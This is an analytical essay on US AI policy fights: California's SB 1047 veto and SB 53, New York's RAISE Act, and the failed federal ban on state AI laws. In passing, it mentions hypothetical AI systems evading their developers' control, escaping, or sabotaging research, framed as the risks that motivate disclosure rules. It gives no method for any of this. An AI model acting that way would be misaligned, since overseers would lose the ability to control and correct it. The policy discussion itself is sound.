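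By June, 39 organisations had registered support. Most were AI safety groups, student societies and small technology firms, but they also included the California council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and the progressive network Indivisible CA StateStrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The committee quoted the AI principles of TechEquity, which Bracy runs, but TechEquity was not on the list of supporters. It may have disliked the emphasis on catastrophe or been busy with other bills.

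Nineteen organisations were opposed. Nearly all were business associations, including one for land title companies and one for firms that supply roadwork barriers. The barrier firms probably had no position on superintelligence and joined because the California Chamber of Commerce had organised the opposition, so a list like this is poor evidence of what each member believed about AI.

The coalition became more varied over the summer. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred people in Hollywood. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Talk of catastrophe evidently did not prevent Musk, actors and a service workers' union from supporting the same bill, though we can't tell who else might have joined without such talk.

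### Objections to the premise and to the remedy

Most organised opponents attacked the bill's remedy. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its risky uses, set vague requirements and made developers liable for what other people did with their models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill would entrench the largest companies. Neither group argued in its statement to the committee that AI could never cause mass casualties. OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing this too, because its chief executive had signed the extinction statement.

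Other critics did reject the premise. Zoe Lofgren, a California representative and the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that fears of losing control of AI were premature and that a law based on them would damage open research. The disputed claim may have kept Lofgren from supporting the bill, but she also objected to the remedy, and her district is in Silicon Valley.

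Wiener softened the bill several times. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that he dropped a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, although he also moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026. The Senate had passed an early version 32 to 1, but more senators voted against the milder final version. It passed 30 to 9 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill's full name. By then the large companies and several Democratic members of Congress had campaigned against the bill, and their opposition seems to have mattered more than the concessions.

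Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he accepted the premise, agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and explicitly disagreeing with people who saw no problem to solve. But he rejected using a model's size and cost to decide which developers to regulate. Small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict rules to large models even when they were doing something harmless, and did not take into account whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

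Newsom's veto message may make him sound more convinced than he was. At a technology conference twelve days earlier, he had asked which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, said he couldn't solve for everything, and worried that SB 1047 would have a chilling effect on the industry. He was also rejecting a popular bill from his own party, which gave him good reason to say he shared the bill's aims.

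### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and encourage outside testing. It did not endorse any bill.

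The group made its argument conditional on the disputed claim. In a March 2025 draft, it wrote that it was uncertain whether people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but that if they are, the consequences of doing nothing would be very serious. Both readers who doubt the forecast and readers who believe it can accept that statement. But it assumes that the forecast isn't absurd, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero.

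Wiener used these recommendations to expand SB 53, a smaller bill he had introduced in January 2025. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The main differences were in what the two bills required:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage in some categories | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
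| Loss of control | Serious crimes by a model with limited human supervision | Certain crimes by a model without meaningful supervision, or a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban, but large developers must publish a safety framework and risk assessments |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
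| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training, or 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Final Senate vote | 30 to 9 | 29 to 8 |

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on training could have faced a $10 million fine for a first violation, ten times the maximum under SB 53. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the fine could have been a hundred times the SB 53 maximum.

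SB 53 kept the disputed claim and in one respect made it more explicit. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, and its findings mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks, while the findings in SB 1047 mention only weapons and cyberattacks. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, so a reference to losing control of AI was not enough to make him veto a bill.

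The youth-led group Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the political arm of the Center for AI Safety as the third sponsor. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, but asked Newsom to treat companies that follow federal or European rules as complying with California's. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet remained opposed. They complained that the bill overlooked smaller developers whose models might also be dangerous, an argument that presupposes the danger, as Newsom's veto message did.

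### Why the two bills are not a clean test

A clean test would keep the demands the same and change only the argument. California's later bill, by the same author, had similar premises but required much less. The result is consistent with the simple view that companies and governors prefer weak rules to strong ones, whatever reasons people give for them.

The two Senate votes were nearly identical, so the outcomes differed because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. His stated objection to SB 1047, that it would miss small but dangerous models, does little to explain the change, because SB 53 misses them too. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom could reasonably reply that a rough threshold is acceptable in a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents, but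 not in one that can block a release. But that would mean he objected mainly to the burden on companies, and the threshold was secondary.

Several other things changed during that year:

- Newsom had appointed the working group himself, so signing a bill based on its report carried less risk for him.
- OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which asks for similar safety documents, so complying with SB 53 would cost them little extra.
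- In July 2025 the US Senate had refused to block state AI laws, while Congress still had no law of its own to put in their place.
- In May 2025 Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The last of these is especially relevant to argument bundling. Part of the claim about catastrophe had become easier to believe, so the same argument may have persuaded more people in 2025 than in 2024. The evidence was mostly about biological weapons, with much less about machines escaping control.

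The comparison rules out the view that lawmakers will reject any bill that mentions a catastrophe. It doesn't show whether Newsom would have signed a version of SB 1047 built entirely around corporate self-interest. I still think the bills' remedies mostly explain his two decisions.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a third case, in which the demand changed while the advocates and the justification stayed much the same. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, and prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Fines could reach $10 million for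 a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that replaced much of its text with language from SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and planned a new oversight office in its financial regulator.

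Hochul's changes weakened the rules, but the final law still addresses catastrophic risk. This supports the idea that governors bargain mainly over the remedy, and it's better evidence than the California pair because it concerns one bill in one year. However, the result isn't independent of California's. California had already signed SB 53, companies were asking states to match it, and President Trump had just ordered his administration to challenge state AI rules. These circumstances made copying SB 53 a convenient compromise, largely regardless of what anyone thought about extinction risk.

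### The case for stating the claim openly

The laws in California and New York could be defended without the most disputed forecast, but some other demands could not. Hardly anyone would support a worldwide halt to superintelligence just because companies shouldn't be the only ones checking their own safety. Some smaller measures also depend on the forecast. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company. The public doesn't use these models, so they can't defraud a customer or give a teenager bad advice. The rule makes much more sense to someone who thinks such a model might escape, sabotage research or help build a dangerous successor. Advocates who never mention these possibilities will struggle to explain the rule, and legislators may give it up in negotiations.

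Honesty is another reason. If advocates are mainly worried about extinction but talk only about fraud, opponents can find their essays and accuse them of hiding an agenda. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how years of closed-door work with officials and donors have made people suspicious. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts, the most common complaints about their own movement were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. One of them, the researcher Richard Ngo, said outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the movement's stated motives when acting on those motives leads to the same results as deliberately seeking power. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists, who fund much of the field, as almost as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the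 devil".

Open advocacy has its own risks. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. Transformer argues that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence, and notes that decades of climate warnings haven't led to the violence one might expect. One attack can't settle whether warnings about AI contributed, but it gives campaigners a reason to be careful about how they describe the people building AI, even if they say exactly what they think about the danger.

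Some in the movement also fear that other issues will crowd out extinction risk. The policy writer Anton Leicht worries that a popular campaign about jobs, children and data centres would push it out of whatever law eventually passes. He thinks the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both.

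Alex McCoy of Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI anyway and that organised constituencies will decide what the law contains. He says people who worry about jobs and surveillance are responding to "symptoms" whose underlying cause is a small group of unaccountable investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, wants to take "side roads" to the same destination. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so the movement has no public prominence to lose.

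McCoy's answer works for building support but is less convincing as a basis for drafting a law. Taking power from executives would not necessarily make a model safe, since a public agency could also lose control of it.

Each side of the original dispute now believes the other is crowding it out. Both could be right about different things, since safety researchers have attracted a great deal of philanthropic money, while state legislators have introduced far more bills on deepfakes, privacy and children's safety than on catastrophic risk.

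Advocates can be open about a belief without making their demand depend on it. Someone testifying for audits could say that she fears extinction, that many of her allies don't, and that the audits are worthwhile either way. Opponents would then have no hidden belief to expose, and listeners would know they could support the audits without accepting her forecast. She would still lose some listeners, because people who find the fear ridiculous may judge her other arguments more harshly.

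### Do the rules follow from the fear?

In Palladium, Landau-Taylor argues that the usual regulations wouldn't help even if superintelligence is possible, close and likely to be hostile. He thinks slowing AI down is useful only if society will make better decisions later, but that American institutions are getting worse and campaigners can't agree on what to do with the extra time. If they persuade Washington that AI is the key to the future, he expects the government to build it for military purposes, probably with the same researchers.

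Landau-Taylor finds only one proposal "locally valid", meaning that its conclusion follows if you grant its premises. This is Yudkowsky's plan to stop AI development until scientists can engineer far more intelligent humans, who might then build superintelligence safely. Landau-Taylor considers the plan hopeless in practice. Even if the technology took only 25 years to invent, the first people engineered with it would need another 25 to grow up, so the world would have to enforce a ban for half a century.

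His objection to delay is weaker than it looks. He says the movement argues that research to make AI powerful is progressing faster than research to make it safe. If so, slowing the first while the second continues would narrow the gap, even under an incompetent government. In practice, a rule that slows one kind of work may slow both, because safety researchers often need the newest models for their experiments. In January 2025, he also saw no reason to think general AI was coming soon, a view that has since become much harder to hold.

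The criticism mostly doesn't apply to SB 53, because the bill doesn't try to delay anything. It makes companies disclose how they test for dangers and report when something goes wrong. Landau-Taylor's premises are those of someone already nearly certain of catastrophe, but a legislator who thinks the chance is 5% can want that information to decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

The criticism applies better to supporters' arguments for SB 1047. The attorney general could not collect a fine of 10% of training costs after human extinction, but penalties can deter a company from carelessness that might cause a $500 million cyberattack, the sort of harm the bill defined. Supporters who invoked extinction were citing a harm much larger than the bill's penalties could address, and they invited the reply that the penalties were too small.

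Landau-Taylor's prediction about military programmes is harder to assess from state laws. Both California bills planned public computing for AI research, which fits his general point that governments tend to support technologies they consider important, but a computing cluster for universities is very different from a weapons programme. He recommends improving institutions so that officials understand the industries they regulate and universities are free of fraud. People can support that whether they expect superintelligence next year or never, though it gives legislators much less to vote on than an audit bill does.

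## Claims that AI is unstoppable, and the fight over banning state AI laws

California's 2024 attempt to regulate frontier AI probably helped inspire a campaign to stop states from regulating AI at all, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, which details how the campaign began. The campaign's supporters relied heavily on the claim that AI is unstoppable.

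### The argument for blocking state laws

The strongest case for banning state AI laws starts with the claim that no American state can stop AI, because companies and governments elsewhere will build it anyway. On this view, Americans can only influence who builds the best systems, and China will take the lead if American companies slow down. State laws with different definitions and deadlines slow those companies down, and startups suffer most because they can't afford lawyers in every state. One strict state can also set the rules for the whole country, since a company can't easily train a separate model for each state. Supporters conclude that Congress should block state AI laws now, even if it needs years to agree on a federal law.

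President Trump adopted much of this reasoning in his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and states that, to win it, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

The parts of this joint argument are not equally convincing. The first is the easiest to accept, because no state legislature controls what laboratories in other countries do. But the stronger claim that nobody can even slow AI conflicts with American policy, since the United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to hold China back. That claim also undermines the case for a ban on state AI laws, because if nothing could slow AI, state laws couldn't either. Supporters can avoid the contradiction by saying that AI will arrive regardless,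 but that policy could still affect which country leads.

The part about China is plausible but disputed. Obsolete reported in June 2025 that China had cut America's lead from years to months, so even a short delay might matter. Schneier and Sanders doubt that any country will win a lasting monopoly. If they are right, falling behind briefly would matter less. People who agree about the race can also disagree about how much harm at home to accept in order to win it.

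The claim that state laws cause serious delay has the weakest support. Obsolete asked supporters of the ban to name AI laws that place contradictory requirements on companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that backed the ban, replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, but he gave no example of a contradiction. Colorado required employers to keep hiring data and California let people have their data deleted, but California exempted data that another law requires a company to keep.

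Different rules can be expensive to follow even if they never contradict each other. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) notes that businesses have long complained about the cost of complying with California's privacy law. Obsolete points out that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has been catching up anyway. That is evidence against the idea that any regulation is fatal, but China's rules are national, so it is little help in estimating the cost of complying with fifty sets of state rules. To judge the argument, Congress would need an estimate of how many months state laws delay American developers.

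Even a good estimate would justify blocking only some of the laws, because others, such as a law against AI-generated sexual images of children, do not delay the training of frontier models. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the ban would probably override, including rules on deepfakes and automated phone scams.

The last step, blocking state laws before Congress has any of its own, divided even the people who wanted a national standard. In February 2025, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became one of the ban's main supporters in the House, told a conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Three months later, the House voted to block state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them.

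### AGI and the end of the argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that companies use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to shut down policy debates. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. AI Now calls it "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promised benefits are so large that any objection seems petty. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, played down the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. His reasoning implies that society should build the data centres and rely on AGI for a solution.

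AI Now thinks the forecast also makes AI seem inevitable, since if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. This gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use. It also shuts out nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who object to facial recognition in schools, because only engineers seem qualified to discuss the change. AI Now compares this to the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars on AI in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed to meet its goals.

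AI Now combines this criticism with a more doubtful claim, that today's models are shallow and AGI is mostly marketing. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The models' progress since then has made "shallow" hard to defend, but the criticism about shutting down debate doesn't depend on that claim. A nurse who expects AGI within two years has at least as much reason to want a say as one who expects it never to arrive, because a forecast can make a decision more urgent without showing which decision is right.

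Trump's order doesn't mention AGI. In the fight over state laws, "winning the race" served as the kind of goal AI Now describes, one so important that it overrides every other concern. It didn't settle the argument, and Congress twice declined to pass the ban.

AI Now also blames people who warn about existential risk for making AI sound all-powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. But the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known groups giving such warnings, lobbied against the ban.

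### The ten-year ban and the broadband money

The idea seems to have started with Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, who in May 2024 proposed a "learning period" without new state rules. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans, and several companies requested preemption of state laws. Most asked for less than Congress later considered. Google wanted a national framework, and OpenAI suggested a voluntary one. The trade group TechNet asked for a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards existed.

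The House of Representatives went much further on 22 May 2025, when it passed Trump's budget bill by one vote with a clause barring states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the clause was a "fluke" that came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist said the largest companies wanted it but worried that asking for it would look greedy.

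Putting the ban in a budget bill meant it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. But under the Byrd rule, everything in a budget bill must have a real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore proposed that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new funding. The Senate's parliamentarian, who applies the rule, surprised both sides by accepting this.

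The new money belonged to a $42.5 billion programme to bring broadband to places without good internet access. Early versions of Cruz's text might have let the government take back a state's share of the whole programme, even if the state refused the new money. After the parliamentarian reopened her decision, Cruz's side limited that risk to states that accepted some of the $500 million.

This arrangement weakened the rationale for the ban. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from the programme, but Montana's share equalled 22% of its state budget and New York's only 0.3%. New York could easily have refused the money and kept its AI laws, while Montana would have been tempted to give up its AI laws. Companies would still have faced different rules in different states, and the states most likely to regulate them would have had the least reason to stop.

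### The five-year compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the Republican Cruz most needed to persuade. Her state has a large music industry and a law, the ELVIS Act, that protects artists from AI copies of their voices. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a version of the ban that would last five years instead of ten and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses.

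The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Opponents quickly told Blackburn's allies that this condition would let companies challenge the laws she wanted to save. Calemine (2025), who directs government affairs for the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, told senators that the compromise was in one way worse than the original because it could also stop people from using common law, such as the rules on negligence and fraud, against AI companies.

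Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, 30 June. She joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing to delete the whole ban, as The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) had urged senators to do. Shortly after four the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Cruz voted against his own proposal. The only vote against deletion came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole.

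### Who opposed the ban, and why

The opponents had little in common except their vote recommendation. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns on technology policy, gathered more than 140 organisations behind a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), that rejected every version of the ban. Others wrote their own letters, with their own reasons:

- State attorneys general: 40 of them, from both parties, said the ban would cancel laws against explicit deepfakes, scam calls and software that helps landlords set rents.
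- Republican governors: 17 told Congress that states should be able to protect their citizens. The Republican governors (2025) also objected that Congress was "burying" such a large change in a budget bill without a public debate.
- Republican state legislators: in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*, Dan Knodl of Wisconsin asked Congress not to put handcuffs on states that could try out policies for it.
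- Unions: the AFL-CIO (2025) and its allies listed dangers by trade, including secret algorithms that set nurses' schedules and software that monitors warehouse workers in bathrooms. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien (2025), in *'Big, beautiful' bill could give a free pass for Big Tech*, blamed lobbying by companies that were already using AI to eliminate jobs.
- The NAACP and other civil rights groups: more than 50 organisations warned mainly about algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).
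- Child-safety groups and parents: Megan Garcia, who has sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, said the ban would let companies sell dangerous products without consequences.
- AI safety groups: along with state lawmakers, they called the ban a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability, as Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported for the Associated Press.
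- Evangelicals: CalMatters names the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents, although it doesn't report the association's reasons.

Trial lawyers also opposed the ban because they feared it would block lawsuits by people whom AI had injured or defrauded. Their statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a title that describes alternative arguments well. The committee's Democrats presumably wrote the document, since Cruz was the chairman.

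Very few of these reasons depend on a forecast. The unions didn't need a consistent view of what AI can do. In the same letter, they complained both that the government was replacing federal experts with "shoddy AI systems" and that AI threatened the livelihoods of writers and performers. They also wrote that nobody could predict what AI would be able to do next year, let alone in ten years. A skeptic and someone who expects superintelligence could both accept that uncertainty as a reason not to ban state laws for a decade.

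People could also oppose the ban without disliking AI. The NewsGuild-CWA (2025), a union of journalists, told senators that its members used AI in their work and that it had negotiated more than three dozen contracts covering its use. The union wanted states to remain free to add protections.

One prominent opponent of the ban did use a disputed claim. Alluding to the *Terminator* films, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, refused to support "skynet and the rise of the machines" by "destroying federalism". Someone who found the Skynet claim silly could still agree with her about federalism. She threatened to vote against the budget bill if it returned to the House with the ban in it, which mattered because the House had passed the bill by one vote.

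The governors provide the best evidence about the argument that the US must beat China, because they accepted this most emotional part of the case for the ban and still rejected the ban. They wrote that they fully recognised AI dominance as the next front in competition with "Communist China", and they supported Trump's goal of winning. But they refused to sacrifice their citizens' health and safety for it, and said states could restrain AI's worst excesses while encouraging its growth.

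### New attempts and smaller demands

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language and that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put it in the annual defence bill. Trump asked Congress to include it, according to *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (Insurance Journal, 2025).

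Much of the summer's coalition came back. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists officials from conservative states such as Mississippi and Tennessee alongside those from California and New York. At the start of December, Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat partly to an alliance ranging from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, but mostly blames Scalise and Cruz for again offering no meaningful federal rules in return.

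Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

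The order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued this at every stage. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that existing federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

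Legal threats may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. But Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

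The proposals in Congress stayed broad throughout 2025 and became much narrower in 2026:

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal rules offered in return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | None | Passed the House by one vote |
| June 2025 | Cruz's Senate version | The same, but only in states that took new money | None | Gave way to the compromise |
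| June 2025 | Cruz and Blackburn's compromise | The same for five years, with exemptions | None | Collapsed before the 99 to 1 vote |
| November 2025 | Scalise's plan for the defence bill | AI laws in general | No meaningful standard | Scalise gave up |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Sponsors revised it |
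| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties for developers in three areas | Safety plans and independent audits | Still before Congress in November |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Much the same | Proposal for the next Congress |

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June 2026 draft with Obernolte. It would have left states free to regulate how people use AI, but overridden the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could do the same job better than the states, which is an argument for preemption that doesn't depend on believing in an AI race.

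AI safety groups still objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn a floor under state legislation into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but not the preemption. He accepted the sponsors' most disputed premise and opposed their demand, while members of most coalitions against preemption share a demand but disagree about the premises.

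The FRONTIER Act was narrower and would bar states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas, which were risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* welcomed some of the changes but still opposed the preemption clause. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would give up most of what the industry had wanted from preemption.

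### Why the ban failed

The opponents could work together more easily because they didn't need a shared view of AI. They had to agree only on deleting a clause, so the Teamsters didn't have to decide whether AI was overrated, and the evangelicals didn't have to endorse the NAACP's view of discrimination. Research on earlier coalitions suggests that a loose alliance with a narrow aim can tolerate such disagreements, but this one nearly lost despite its breadth.

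The ban came much closer to surviving than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to delete the ban, opponents needed four Republicans. Six had raised objections by the end: Blackburn, Collins, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott. If Cruz's compromise had satisfied three of them, the ban would probably have survived that vote. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. He had a motive to say so, but Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media, who opposed the ban, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, other Republicans had little reason to defend an unpopular clause that was going to lose.

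Having many separate reasons probably helped most at this point, because in a close vote it raised the chance that one of them would matter to the last undecided senator. An argument about superintelligence or corporate power might have had little effect on a conservative senator from Tennessee, but arguments about children and country musicians had an effect.

Because the coalition's members have different objections, opponents can try to satisfy one group at a time. Cruz offered exemptions for children and artists, and some of those groups might have accepted better-drafted ones. Trump's later promise to leave state child-safety laws alone follows the same strategy. A coalition whose members all had the same objection would be harder to divide this way, but it would probably be smaller.

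Other causes may have mattered as much or more, including federalism, the principle that states keep broad powers of their own. Gundani sees the whole dispute as an argument about federalism. Many opponents, then, did share a premise about who should make rules, rather than about AI. When Cruz listed the people who "hated the moratorium", he named China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but left out the Republican governors and attorneys general who were harder to dismiss. Some other opponents treated federalism more as a means than a principle, since they would happily have accepted a strong national law.

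Axios reported that the threat to broadband money also hurt the ban, because groups could warn every state that it might lose part of the $42 billion. This explains some of the alarm in the summer of 2025, especially in rural states. It explains the December defeat less well, because the Republican leaders' bill did not centre on broadband grants, although Trump was also considering an order to cut funds to states at the time.

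Congress's failure to offer federal rules in return explains both defeats better. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and objected that it would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. Blackburn also wanted federal laws on children's safety and privacy before Congress blocked state laws. The later proposals included federal duties for AI companies and attracted Democratic sponsors for the first time. But they also targeted far fewer state laws, so it's hard to tell which change won the Democrats over. None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026, so a federal substitute may be necessary for preemption but not sufficient.

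Party politics also gave Senate Democrats good reason to vote against any part of Trump's budget bill, whatever they thought about AI. A consultant to the ban's opponents told Obsolete that the industry made a mistake by attaching the ban to that bill. Prominent Democrats had helped the industry defeat SB 1047 in California, but now they could hardly side with Cruz and Trump.

The ban's opponents shared no premise about AI, which explains well why they were so numerous and varied but only partly explains why the ban was defeated. The ban might well have passed against the same coalition if the bill had included a decent federal standard.

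### Andrew Ng's charge

A coalition with so many reasons can look opportunistic to a supporter of preemption. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) accuses an "anti-AI coalition" of promoting whatever concern sways the public at the moment. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find the most alarming message. He cites a British study in which warnings of extinction did poorly and warnings about AI in warfare and the environment did better, and he expects campaigners to switch to those subjects.

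Ng wrote this in March 2026, the week the White House published its proposal for a national AI framework, and he supported the proposal. His own argument for preemption, which doesn't depend on any claim about China, is that one badly designed state law could hold back AI development across the country. He would still let states regulate their own use of AI and enforce their general consumer laws.

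Ng's charge doesn't distinguish between a single group that keeps changing its reason and many groups that want the same vote for different reasons. The two look alike from outside, but the opponents of the 2025 ban were mostly the second kind. Garcia didn't choose children's safety because it did well in a survey, and unions objected to automation long before ChatGPT. Ng suggests checking whether a group's position is consistent, and the AFL-CIO passes that test. Its letters of June and November 2025 used the same sentence about stripping communities of the ability to safeguard workers and the public. However, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the ban in between, so the AFL-CIO had no need to look for a new message.

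The charge is fairer when applied to parts of the AI safety movement, where some people who mainly fear extinction have decided to campaign about jobs and children instead. They can answer it by being open about their main worry, and Ng is right to be suspicious if they hide it. But a hidden motive doesn't make a claim about jobs false, and Ng himself says that job losses, children's welfare and AI in warfare deserve serious attention.

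Supporters of preemption choose their messages carefully too. American Edge, a lobbying group backed by Meta, spent more than a million dollars on advertising for the ban. Its recent advertisements had featured manufacturers, one of whom warned against letting China get the upper hand. Trump's order also gives several reasons for overriding state laws, including the cost of different rules and a claim that Colorado could force models to give false answers in the name of equality. Offering several reasons would count against both sides if it were a sign of bad faith.

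Ng's most serious concern is that exaggerated fears lead to bad laws. He says oil companies spread fear of nuclear power, and that millions of people died early from air pollution because countries burned other fuels instead. Accidents and high construction costs also did much to turn people against nuclear plants. But his general point is sound, and it also applies to exaggerated fears of losing the AI race to China. In June 2025 such fears nearly helped to block laws against scam calls and sexual deepfakes, which had almost nothing to do with the race.

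## Opposition to data centres and the 2026 midterm elections

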